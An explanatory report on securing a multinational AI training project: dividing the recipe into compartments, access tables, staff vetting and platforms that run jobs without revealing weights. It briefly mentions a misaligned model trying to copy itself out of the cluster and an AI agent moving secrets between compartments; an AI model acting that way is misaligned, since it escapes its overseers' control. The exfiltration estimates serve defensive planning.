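# Infrastructure controls that let national staff train AI models without seeing the full recipe or the weights

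## What the project wants to share and what it wants to keep back

Training a leading AI model takes a cluster of thousands of specialised chips, wired together to work on a single computation. Few states can pay for a cluster alone, but several can share the cost, build it in one member state (the host state) and send their own researchers and engineers to work on it. These national staff keep their ties to the government that sent them, and many will return to it.

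The members of such a project want their staff to train models, try out ideas and study how the models work, because otherwise they couldn't use the laboratory they are funding. They also want to stop any one member from taking the finished model, or instructions complete enough to build it again. These aims conflict, and infrastructure controls are the technical part of the compromise. They include software that runs a researcher's job without letting the researcher open the files it uses, hardware that hides its memory from the people who operate it, limits on what data may leave, and records of who did what.

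No joint project is known to run this way. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, which guard their models against thieves and, to a lesser degree, against their own employees. The rest comes from security standards, hardware studies and shared facilities in other fields. Few of these arrangements involve colleagues who answer to different governments, so how well they would work in a joint project is partly a matter of judgement.

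### How training works

A large language model is a very long calculation that uses learned numbers called weights. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on protecting AI data centres, describes the weights as "massive matrices" in the talk *Security*. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

Training starts with random weights and a large amount of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds the model a sequence of them. The model turns each token into a row of numbers and passes the rows through a stack of layers, each of which combines them with some of the weights. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The last layer outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and computes the loss, a single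 number that is high when the model gave that token a low probability.

The program then works out, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The whole set of answers is the gradient, and it has one entry per weight. A further piece of software, the optimizer, uses the gradient to shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version:

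new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the step size. Practical optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients for each weight, which take up a lot of memory. The loop repeats over trillions of tokens. Chips fail during training, so the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's state, so that the run can resume from there. Later stages of training use much the same loop on other material, such as answers that people or other models have scored.

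The recipe is everything needed to reproduce the weights: the architecture (how the layers fit together), the mix of data, the optimizer, the settings and how they change during the run, and the code that joins these parts. A researcher who wants to improve the model usually changes one part, trains a small model, and checks whether the loss falls faster. This is hard to do well while knowing nothing about the other parts, which causes most of the difficulty in designing the controls.

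### What a departing member should be unable to do

The project aims to prevent a member that leaves from continuing alone at the same level, which is a narrower aim than secrecy. The member's staff will still go home with skills they gained on the project, and no control can remove those.

A member that leaves with the weights can run today's model and train it further for its own purposes. Thiergart points out that a thief can also remove the safety training. A member that leaves with the recipe can build the model again, and perhaps its successor, but this costs far more because it needs a large cluster of its own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a plan for mid-sized economies to pool their AI efforts, projects that the cost of hardware for a leading cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to about $21 billion in 2028,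 and the cost of a single leading training run from $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion, though it says the method behind these estimates is shaky. If the figures are even roughly right, a small member can do little with a recipe except trade it to a state that has the chips. A copy of the weights is useful to every member, because running a model takes a small fraction of the hardware needed to train it.

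Secrets also lose value as training methods improve, so a control that only delays a leak by a year is still worth having. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, reports that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a member that left with a complete recipe and learned nothing afterwards would, a year later, need nearly three times as much computing as the remaining members to get the same result. The pace may be different now, and a departing member with good researchers would make some progress of its own.

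The two secrets are also linked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, and they treat protecting the weights as a step to complete before adding protection for the techniques.

### Five assets and their sizes

The project has five things to protect, which differ in size by a factor of billions. Which controls can work for each depends largely on its size. The figures below are calculated for a hypothetical model with one trillion weights.

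| Asset | Rough size | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 terabytes; 14 terabytes for a full checkpoint | 2 bytes per weight; 12 more for the optimizer's state, including a more precise copy of the weight |
| Training data | 80 terabytes | 20 trillion tokens at about 4 bytes each |
| Code | 40 megabytes | One million lines at 40 bytes each |
| Recipe | 1 megabyte written out in full; 3 kilobytes for one key trick | About 300 pages; one page |
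| Model outputs | 2 kilobytes per answer; 2 gigabytes for a million answers | 500 tokens per answer |

Sending two terabytes of weights over a network takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. If the project caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, it takes 23 days, which gives the guards a fair chance of noticing. Thieves can cut that to about six days by rounding the weights to half a byte each, which often leaves a model that still works well. Even then, the weights are bulky and sit on known machines, and the project can monitor the routes out.

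The same cap does not protect a training trick, because one page of text passes through it in three thousandths of a second, and a researcher could also memorise the page. Thiergart considers such secrets much harder to secure than weights because they can be as small as a couple of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that they are held in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of someone's screen. A control for an asset this small has to act before anyone reads it. A patent would not help much, because patenting an idea makes it public. Abecassis and colleagues observe that frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets instead, and a trade secret is worth little once disclosed.

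Data is the largest item in the table, but it matters less as a secret than its size suggests. According to Abecassis and colleagues, most of the data needed for frontier work is publicly available, and the expensive part is the data that experts have labelled and annotated. A leaver could collect much of the public text again, but it would lack the labelled sets and the mix, meaning which sources the project used, in what proportions and after what filtering. The mix fits on a few pages and belongs with the recipe.

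Code falls in between. Its forty megabytes fit on any memory stick, but it has too many files for one person to memorize. Engineers have to read code to fix it, though, and they are most likely to learn how the recipe works from the code that joins its parts together.

Outputs pose a different problem, because the staff's job requires reading them. A few answers reveal little, but a few million can be used to train an imitation of the model, a technique called distillation. Activations are also a kind of output, and they take up much more space than text. If the model has 100 layers and each passes on 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, then a 1,000-token input, about 4 kilobytes of text, produces 3.2 gigabytes of activations. At one megabyte per second, a researcher would need almost an hour to export the activations for that one input. A bandwidth cap tight enough to protect the weights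 therefore also hinders honest research.

### Whom the controls have to hold against

National staff are the obvious worry, even if few of them are spies. They have legitimate access, understand what they see well, and may next work for a ministry or national laboratory that has good reason to ask what they learned. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. Staff can also leak information through carelessness, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list casual conversations and conference talks among the major risks. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence operations and weaknesses in personnel and process as highly feasible routes for every class of adversary, from amateurs to the most capable states.

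Because the building is on its territory, the host state can send in police, pass a law that compels the operating company to cooperate, or cut the power. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, plans for the possibility that the United States, the project's proposed main host, will seize the data centres once the project succeeds. (The note uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) Abecassis and colleagues worry that foreign companies that rent out computing could exploit their physical access to the machines, though they allow that better hardware security might change that assessment.

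The system administrators who keep the cluster running usually have rights that override everyone else's. They can read a machine's memory, copy its disks, change other people's permissions and, unless someone has prevented it, edit the records of their own actions. They may well be citizens of the host country. If a scheme restricts researchers' access to the weights but not administrators', the administrators can still copy them.

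Members may worry that two other members will collude, as well as that one will act alone. If the project splits the recipe so that no country's staff know all of it, two members whose staff know different halves can still put them together by talking to each other. The project therefore has to decide how many colluding members its plan for dividing secrets should withstand.

AI agents, the newest addition, are programs built on a language model that read files, write code and start jobs with little supervision. An agent normally has the same access rights as whoever launched it. A researcher with permission to open ten thousand files might look at fifty, but an agent can go through all of them overnight and write a clear summary of how they fit together, which comes close to writing out the recipe. If the model behind the agent runs on an outside company's servers, every file the agent reads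 leaves the cluster. Thiergart argues that defenders should also treat the models themselves as a new kind of insider threat, since a misaligned model might try to copy itself out of the cluster.

Guarding against all of these parties at once reduces productivity. Thiergart, who wants much stronger security, still thinks the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret government programmes would slow AI companies too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who sort defences into five levels, expect the top two to hurt productivity more when protecting techniques than when protecting weights, because protecting techniques restricts how people talk and work all day.

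### What existing proposals provide

Published plans for joint frontier projects give far more space to money, votes and membership than to who may open which file. Some propose more sharing than the aim described above would allow.

*Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, is probably the most developed proposal on internal security. It puts the project's cost at €30–35 billion over three years. Research programmes would fall into a lower or an upper security tier. Upper-tier work would almost always go to in-house teams, often in secure environments, with very limited outside collaboration. Full members would get access to upper-tier models, while partial members would work only on less sensitive projects. These rules separate programmes and classes of country, but they don't settle how to handle an upper-tier team whose members come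 from several full member states, which is the harder case. The blueprint also counts it as a benefit that scientists will bring techniques back to their home institutions.

Forethought's proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built and owned a global satellite communications network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) introduced the comparison. Forethought turned it into a draft treaty in the 2026 note, but warns that many of the specifics are surely wrong. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and half the data centres. Leaders of all nine founding members would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts among the founders, so that unlocking them would require six of the nine to agree.

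This helps protect against a departing member or a grasping host that holds a stored copy. It does less for a model in use, because the chips need the weights in readable form while they compute. Protecting the weights then requires hardware that shields its own memory, known as a trusted execution environment. The note has no rule about which staff may see what. Its plan is to contract development out to one or more companies, so in practice they would have to decide. A reader who commented on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* in an online forum thought that stopping the technology from spreading in a multilateral project would be "hard, if not impossible", and that this alone might make the idea unworkable. The reader had only searched the report for keywords, but the objection is fair for any plan of this kind.

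An older paper, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* by Hausenloy and colleagues (2023), proposes giving a single international facility a monopoly on advanced AI. It lists security among the consortium's four core characteristics and calls for strict information-security protocols at one of the most secure sites on Earth.

Abecassis and colleagues lean more toward sharing. Their partnership would protect the intellectual property that members bring in, share research findings regularly, and provide for sharing what members develop together, explicitly including industrial secrets. The main text does not discuss staff access. A member that left such a partnership might have a contractual right to much of what the controls are meant to keep back, so the founding agreement has to settle ownership before engineers can configure the controls.

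A project can also decide to have no secrets. OpenEuroLLM, a European effort to build language models, promises to open its data, documentation and training code. This openness removes the need for nearly every control discussed so far, but it gives the recipe to everyone, including states that did not help fund the project.

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, which pools public computing and private investment, as Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of work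 on frontier models. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* suggested teams of mixed nationality for an earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission for a non-profit frontier laboratory, to help direct money and computing to the best projects. It also called protection against espionage and theft vital but did not specify how to provide it. Mixed teams are probably good for research, but they also place one member's staff close to another member's secrets.

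## Dividing the recipe and deciding who may see which part

Before mixed teams start work, the project has to decide whose staff may see which part of the recipe. The usual tool is the compartment, a named body of information with its own list of authorized people. People are listed on a need-to-know basis, meaning they receive only the information their tasks require. The RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gives the most detailed guidance on applying these controls to AI research. It deals with "algorithmic insights", its term for techniques and know-how that materially improve an AI system. The term covers nearly everything in a recipe but excludes raw data and the weights.

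### What the RAND study rests on

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogue 44 attack vectors, or ways to get hold of an insight without permission. They took 38 from an earlier RAND study of weight theft and added six: former employees, conversations in which someone draws secrets out of a colleague, glances over somebody's shoulder, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance inside it, and poisoned training data that makes a model leak insights later. A company would treat most of these as incidents, but in a joint project with mixed teams, several of them are a normal part of working together.

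The evidence behind the catalogue is mostly expert opinion. Twenty specialists took part in a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten remotely in their own time, and the RAND team interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The specialists judged which attacks each class of adversary could carry out and which defences would work. The team then compared the two sets of ratings to find levels of defence that were too weak or too strong. Nearly all the participants came from security, and only one brought expertise in AI research, so the study is probably a better guide to which defences would stop theft than to which would slow research. The participants did discuss that burden, and both supporters of strict measures and those more concerned about the burden agreed that the measures were needed and burdensome, but they disagreed about when they were worth it.

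The result is a scale of five insight security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. Level 1 should stop an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to spend. Level 3 should stop ten professionals with $1 million, and employees who misuse their own access. Level 4 should stop a hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and the help of a state, and level 5 should stop a thousand people with several years and up to $1 billion.

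A researcher on loan whose government asks for secrets doesn't fit neatly on this scale, because they have an employee's access and a state's backing. Level 4 comes closest, since its boundaries should confine even an employee planted by a foreign state to one area of knowledge. A project can also choose a lower level for the recipe than for the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, which might suit a project whose members mostly lack the chips to use a stolen recipe.

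### Where to draw the boundaries

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest drawing boundaries where people need different access, or where the information takes a different form, such as code rather than documents. They would tighten the boundaries around techniques that transfer easily to other models or stay valuable for a long time. In one example, they separate prototypes from production systems. They leave the number of compartments to the organization.

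A company can pick that number for convenience, but in a joint project it depends on how many colluding members the plan must withstand. It is safest to assume that a government can learn whatever its staff can read.

Suppose a project has five members, A to E, and staff from two members can read each part of the recipe, so that the project doesn't lose its only experts on a part when one member leaves. Suppose also that no two members should be able to assemble the whole recipe between them. Each of the ten possible pairs of members must then lack at least one part. If only A and B can read a part, the pairs that lack it are C and D, C and E, and D and E. With three parts, at most nine pairs would lack one, so the project needs at least four parts.

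Four parts are enough if the project assigns them as follows:

- D and E read the data mix.
- A and B read the architecture.
- A and C read the optimizer, its settings and the schedule.
- B and C read the post-training methods, which shape the model after its main training.

No pair could assemble the full recipe by colluding. A and B would still lack the data mix, A and D would lack the post-training methods, and C and E would lack the architecture.

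Protecting the recipe against three colluding members is much harder. Each part is now withheld from only one group of three, and five members make ten such groups, so the recipe must be split into ten parts. The number of boundaries between parts rises from 6 to 45, and researchers will have questions that cross most of them. Protection against pairs is probably the practical limit for a project of this size.

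The parts are not equally valuable, although the arithmetic weights them equally. Any two of A, B and C together hold everything except the data mix, and with enough chips they could search for a good mix by experiment. The project should therefore give D and E whichever part would be hardest to rediscover. It might also give the host state the role of D or E, since the host already controls the building and D and E read only one part each.

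### How the boundaries harden, and what reaches Dr. Chen

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one request through every level of security. At a fictional company, the training team has found a recipe that reaches a given performance with much less computing than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data so that her team can decide what data to prioritize next.

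When the company has almost no security, Dr. Chen asks a colleague for the recipe, and the colleague pastes all of it into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. She downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, the company encrypts and logs its messages and requires a proper login, but Dr. Chen and every other employee can still open the training team's files and read the full recipe.

Level 2 introduces need-to-know as a custom, so the protection depends on managers' judgement. The training team's files are open only to its members and to people with an explicit need. For example, Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data.

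At level 3 the compartments become formal. The training team's compartment is codenamed ALPINE and the data team's is SUMMIT. Staff sign a separate secrecy agreement for each compartment, and the company's identity system, which checks who each user is and what they may open, enforces the access lists. Someone cleared for ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, and sends it to the data team through a logged channel. The monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before.

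Level 4 gives each compartment its own encryption keys, so a thief who controls every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files. Two people from ALPINE must approve Dr. Chen's request, and her copy of the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies it as hers. The operating system also tags any document she writes from the summary and stops her from saving it anywhere unapproved.

At level 5 the two teams work in separate, shielded buildings, and nobody may belong to both compartments at once. Anyone who switches compartments goes through a cooling-off period. Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through an office whose staff may see who is asking for what, but not the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a storage device at an agreed place.

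Dr. Chen gets a summary from level 2 on, so what she learns hardly changes at higher levels. Those levels make it harder for her, or for someone who has broken into her account, to reach anything else, and they slow down each answer. So a project that adopts need-to-know, even just as a custom, has already accepted much of the loss to research.

A project with one cluster can't fully apply level 5, which calls for separate networks, equipment and suppliers for the most sensitive compartments, because a training run has to bring the architecture, data and optimizer together on the same machines. The project can separate people and offices in this way, but the run itself needs another kind of protection. A possible starting point is the level 3 recommendation from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues to combine the pieces only when a job needs them.

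### What a summary leaves out

Suppose Dr. Chen reads in ALPINE's summary that the recipe cuts computing by 30% when a tenth of the training text is computer code, and by 45% when three tenths of it is. (These figures are invented.) Her team buys more code. From the full recipe, she would have learned that the training team saves the code for the last stage of the run, and that this timing accounts for most of the gain. Every number was correct, but the summary's writer left out the schedule because it is secret and nobody had asked about it.

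A summary covers only the questions someone asked and the conditions someone tested. Dr. Chen can't check whether the figures come from one small model or from twenty large ones. If her team changes how it filters the text, the figures may no longer hold, and she has no way to tell. Each follow-up question requires another request, which at level 5 takes the time of two researchers and a security officer. She also loses the chance to notice useful things she wasn't looking for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that keeping people in a single compartment is particularly hard in AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.

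A single summary about one data mix reveals little, but a team that receives twenty, each about a different mix, can also work out fairly well what the recipe is sensitive to. Before approving another summary, the owner of a compartment therefore has to review everything the team has already received. In a joint project, the owner also has to review what that team's governments have received through other teams. An AI coding assistant with access to several compartments can bypass this review by moving material between them without a request.

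It would often be better to let Dr. Chen run the recipe without seeing it. She could submit a data mix, have the cluster train a small model on it with the sealed recipe, and read the loss. She could then investigate her own follow-up questions the same afternoon.

### One clearance regime and five governments

For the most sensitive insights, level 5 limits access to people within a single national clearance regime. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give cleared US persons as the example and rule out routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign staff. In a project of five states, this rule would exclude four members from the work they are paying for. The rule's heading allows an "equivalent verification process" but does not define it.

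A national clearance is meant to find people who might betray the state that grants it. In a joint project, a researcher who is entirely loyal to the government that sent them may take the recipe back to that government. No background check will flag that person, because there is nothing in their background to find. Vetting is still worth doing, since it can catch people who are in debt, open to blackmail or working for a state outside the project, but the recipe has to be divided in a way that guards against loyal staff too.

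One substitute for a single clearance is joint vetting, in which the members agree on common checks and each government carries them out on its own citizens. Governments can check records that private employers can't get. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies face threats from states that no company can handle alone, and that government and industry should work together to build defenses, including vetting adapted to sensitive AI work. But the experts they consulted did not place such vetting among their top ten priorities. Joint vetting also requires each member to trust the others' checks, and a government that wanted to plant someone would be certifying that person itself. A panel from several members could review the files, if the governments were willing to share them.

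The project could also employ a secretariat with its own staff. Like the office that handles Dr. Chen's request at level 5, it could pass questions and answers between compartments without seeing the technical content. It could be small, and members would not have to route their questions through another member's officials. Its staff could make their careers there instead of returning to a ministry after two years. But some jobs require seeing the content, and anyone hired for them will be a citizen of some country. Long contracts and limits on later employment would reduce, but not remove, the risk that staff pass what they learn to their own governments.

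The third substitute grades jobs by how much damage their holders could do. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives every position one of five sensitivity levels. The standard is a preliminary draft from the task force that Thiergart co-leads. Under it, everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the person and their references. The organization repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

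The obligations grow with the level. Staff at level 3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at level 4 must give notice of travel. Staff at level 5, who have custody of the weights, accept restrictions on where they work afterwards. Sensitive operations on the weights need two authorized people, at least one of them from level 5.

The main attraction for a joint project is that the grade belongs to the job, so a Finn and an Italian in the same post would face the same checks. The project could also start without waiting for five governments to agree. But Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is inherently limited and may need government help against the strongest adversaries. They also leave open how to screen people who are not US citizens to the same standard. This is understandable, since the Institute for Security and Technology's *The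 Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group's mission as serving US AI labs. Some of the rules also need rewriting. Nearly every colleague in a joint project is a foreign contact, so it would make more sense for staff to report any conversation with a government, including their own, about technical content.

These substitutes work best together. The project can grade every job, ask governments to vet people for the top grades, and give the secretariat the few jobs that no member would trust another member to fill.

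### An access table for five members

Recording these decisions in a table of who may do what lets software enforce them and an inspector check them. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) provides the basic layout by breaking access down into the aspect of the model, the style of access (such as sampling its outputs, inspecting it or modifying it) and the group that receives it. The paper also notes that earlier research dealt mainly with public access and neglected access by people inside the developer.

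*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes a completed matrix of this kind for outside evaluators, who test a company's models under contract. It has types of access down the side and risks across the top, and each combination is rated high, medium or low. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that type of access.

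They also distinguish model theft from what they call capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the process to build a similar model. They rate access to training data, including the methods used to prepare it, as high risk for reconstruction. They rate reading the model's internals as high risk for theft and medium risk for reconstruction. Changing the internals is the riskiest type of access overall, mainly because it allows sabotage, but they give it no rating for reconstruction. A project worried about a departing member should therefore be most careful about who can read the training data and the model's internals.

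The ratings draw on discussions with 39 experts, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The ratings also concern evaluators who examine a model under contract, whereas national staff spend years building one, so the project has to choose its own entries, although the layout is worth copying.

The table below divides the recipe for the invented project and shows what rights each team has to each part. "Use" means running something by name without opening it, "summary" means seeing a description written by the team that owns it, "read" means opening it, and "change" means editing it. Each right includes the ones before it. The letters show which members staff each team. Integrators and custodians belong to the secretariat.

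| Asset | Data team (D, E) | Architecture team (A, B) | Optimizer team (A, C) | Post-training team (B, C) | Model-study team (all five) | Integrators | Weight custodians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mix and labelled data | change | use | summary | summary | use | read | none |
| Architecture | use | change | summary | use | summary | read | none |
| Optimizer, settings and schedule | summary | summary | change | use | none | read | none |
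| Post-training methods | summary | none | use | change | summary | read | none |
| Code that joins the parts | use | use | use | use | use | change | none |
| Weights and checkpoints | use | use | use | use | use | use | change |
| Activations | none | summary | none | none | read | summary | none |
| Outputs and test results | read | read | read | read | read | read | none |

Dr. Chen would belong to the data team, so she would get a summary of the optimizer and could run the optimizer in her own experiments. For the weights, "change" means permission to copy, move or delete the files. Two custodians from different member states should have to act together to do any of these, which is stricter than the rule in the draft standard. No job includes both the right to read the recipe and the right to copy the weights. The table has no column for cluster administrators because they should have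 no rights to any of these assets, although withholding rights in a table doesn't by itself prevent access by someone who controls the machines.

Some entries follow from others because, as Kembery and colleagues warn, access to one component can reveal another. Anyone who can read activations can count the layers and see how wide each one is, so denying the model-study team a summary of the architecture would be pointless. "Use" can also reveal information. If architecture researchers can run the sealed data mix and then a mix of their own, they can compare the two losses to see how good their guess was. With enough attempts, they could get close to the real mix.

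Hurel and colleagues rate evaluation data as a medium risk for reconstruction, because test results show what a developer can do and where its work is heading. In the table, every research team still gets these results, since people can't improve a model without knowing how well it performs.

The integrators are the weakest point because they read all four parts. One who remembers the recipe and takes it home would undo the division between members. The project can keep the number of integrators small and put them at the highest sensitivity level. It could also split the joining code so that each integrator sees only two parts, but then nobody would understand the whole run when it fails.

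## Building a platform that runs staff jobs without opening the sealed parts

Under the access table, most teams may use most parts of the recipe but not read them. For this, the project needs a permissioned training platform, software that accepts training jobs, checks them against each user's rights and runs them on the user's behalf. Researchers refer to a sealed component by name, and only the platform opens the file.

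### One job, from Dr. Chen's desk to her result

Dr. Chen's data team has a new way of filtering web pages. She wants to know whether training on text filtered this way lowers the loss under the project's current recipe, but she can't see the architecture or the optimizer.

She starts from the published interface, a document that tells staff what each component takes in and gives back. It doesn't explain how any of them works. She writes a short job file:

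```
data:          chen-filter-14     (her own)
architecture:  arch-current       (sealed)
optimizer:     opt-current        (sealed)
model size:    1 billion weights
tokens:        20 billion
report:        test loss, 40 readings
```

When the job starts, the platform replaces each component's name with one fixed version and records which version it used. Otherwise, if the optimizer team improved its component between two of her runs, she might credit her filter with a gain that came from the new optimizer.

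She then tests the job on her own workstation with a toy model that has a public architecture, an ordinary optimizer and a few million weights. The test catches typing errors and files in the wrong format, but it can't show whether the filter helps or reproduce faults that appear only with the real components.

Her filter is a program, so a reviewer from the secretariat has to read it before it runs near anything secret. The reviewer looks for code that opens files it doesn't need or writes data to places it shouldn't. The platform then builds the program from the reviewed source and signs it, which means attaching a number computed from the program and a secret key. If anyone changes a single character afterwards, the signature no longer matches and the machines won't run the program. A job that only changes the proportions of a data mix contains no new code and can skip this step.

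The platform next checks the user's rights to every line of the job file against the access table. It must also check what role each file plays. Suppose Dr. Chen entered the name of the sealed optimizer settings on the data line. She has the right to use that file and the platform has the right to read it, so a check of rights alone would let her train a model on the settings and then get the model to recite them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a user gets a program to misuse rights that she lacks. Because the platform can open nearly everything, its code needs the strictest review.

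The job now runs, and Dr. Chen waits about 80 minutes for it to finish. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, which comes to 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations here. The job uses 64 chips, which each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second.

The training program logs much more than she asked for, including the current learning rate, the size of the gradient and, when something fails, pieces of other people's code. The platform sends her only the fields on an approved list. She receives forty test losses and compares them with forty from the old filter.

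### Filling in a form

A platform could give Dr. Chen much less freedom than this. The most restrictive design is a fixed job template, in which the user supplies data and fills in a few settings. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains a finished model further on a customer's examples, works this way. Customers can set the batch size from 1 to 256, the number of passes over the data from 1 to 50, and a multiplier for the learning rate. The multiplier is useful for a joint project because a researcher can ask for twice the usual rate without knowing it. The service is closing, and a customer who quoted the company's notice in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* reported that existing customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027.

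Amazon's Nova Forge is closer to what the project needs, because customers can start from one of Amazon's checkpoints and, according to AWS, mix their own data with Amazon's. An example settings file from AWS offers a choice of 4, 8 or 16 machines and has the comment "do not change" beside the model's type and location. A comment wouldn't stop a determined user, so a joint project should leave such lines out of the form and fill them in on the server.

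Templates reveal the least because users supply no code. They suit Dr. Chen when she changes only the proportions of a mix. They are nearly useless to the architecture team, whose job is to make changes that the templates' designers didn't foresee.

### Writing the loop while the service holds the weights

Tinker, a service from Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines, gives users more control. The user writes the training loop on their own computer, and at each step the loop calls the service, which holds the weights and does the heavy computing. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* documents the main calls: one sends a batch of data and computes the gradient, another updates the weights, and a third saves them so the user can sample from the model.

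Users can even invent their own loss function without uploading any code. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how:

1. The server runs the model on the user's batch and returns the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) that the model gave each target token.
2. The user's computer calculates the loss from these numbers, and then how much the loss would change if each log-probability moved slightly.
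3. The user sends those rates of change back.
4. The server multiplies each log-probability by its rate, adds up the products, and computes the gradient of the sum.

Write ℓᵢ for the log-probabilities, L for the user's loss and cᵢ = ∂L/∂ℓᵢ for the rates of change, which the server treats as fixed. The server then works with the simpler loss S = Σ cᵢℓᵢ. By the chain rule,

∂S/∂w = Σ cᵢ · ∂ℓᵢ/∂w = ∂L/∂w

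so the gradient is exactly right, although the server never learns the formula for L and the user never sees a weight. With its extra pass over the batch, this method needs 1.5 times the computing of an ordinary gradient call and can take up to three times as long. For a joint project this looks like a good bargain, since no code from the post-training team has to run beside the weights.

A joint project should return only the log-probabilities and the total loss to the user, because a full gradient would help the user work out how the optimizer behaves. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* lists only those two outputs, but the reference for the gradient call also mentions gradients.

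Tinker lets users download the weights they train. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* describes a type of checkpoint meant for download, which users fetch through temporary links. They can also download a checkpoint saved for resuming training, because the tool described in Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.weights.download* converts it first. Only checkpoints saved for sampling can't be downloaded.

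Tinker users typically take away an adapter. Tinker commonly uses LoRA, which freezes the base model's weights and trains two thin matrices whose scaled product is added to a layer's weights. For a layer of 16,000 by 16,000 weights, matrices of rank 32 hold about one million numbers instead of 256 million. Thinking Machines explains that users get a complete model by merging the adapter with a base model from a public collection. Even the company's own model, Inkling, has public weights, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Tinker is therefore good evidence that researchers can write training loops remotely, but it doesn't show that such a service would keep a base model secret from users who want it.

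To adapt the design, a joint project would remove the export calls and keep every checkpoint inside the cluster under a name. Adapters would have to stay inside too, because the shapes of their matrices reveal the number and width of the layers they attach to. The server would set the learning rate, which Tinker's users choose themselves. This is technically easy, since in a similar system documented in Together AI's *API Reference*, a single call applies the gradient, limits its size, updates the weights and advances the learning-rate schedule, all on the server.

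### Sending the code to the secret

Some research needs code that runs right next to the protected material. The best-documented example is OpenSAFELY, a medical research platform led by the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute, which lets analysts study patient records from across England without seeing them. It began with COVID-19, and the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) announced its opening to other subjects in February 2026.

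The steps resemble Dr. Chen's. According to the Bennett Institute (2025), analysts write code on their own computers and test it on randomly generated dummy data with the same structure as the real records. Once the code works, they submit it, and the platform runs it automatically inside the secure data centre. They can then view tables, graphs and log files in an area called Airlock, which blocks very large files and certain file types.

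Before anything leaves Airlock, two people who have taken a course and passed an exam check it independently. According to OpenSAFELY, each of them marks every file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. They finish most requests in under seven days. Although a week is tolerable for a medical paper, it is far too slow for a researcher who tries several ideas a day. A training platform would have to release plain numbers automatically and save human checkers for graphs, text samples and anything else without a fixed format.

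OpenSAFELY keeps a public record of all activity on real patient data, with links to the code, so outsiders can look for abuse. A joint project can't publish its jobs this way, because the optimizer team's code is one of the things the project is meant to hide.

The other, more awkward difference is that the secrets in medical research concern single patients, whereas a training recipe is a fact about the whole run. Medical results concern large groups, so averaging over thousands of people hides the secrets and leaves the finding intact. Averaging doesn't hide a learning rate or a data mix, and it may even make them clearer by removing noise.

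OpenSAFELY also has an equivalent of the integrators. According to its security page, ordinary users see only aggregated results and logs, but a small number of platform staff can open patient-level data to fix problems. Running users' code without giving them direct access greatly reduces the number of people who can see the secret, but not to zero.

| Design | What staff supply | What they don't see | Main way secrets leak | Best suited to |
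|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Data and a few settings | Code, weights, sealed settings | Comparing results of many jobs | Data team |
| Training API | A loop, batches and their own loss | Weights, architecture, server-side optimizer | Detailed results after every step | Post-training team |
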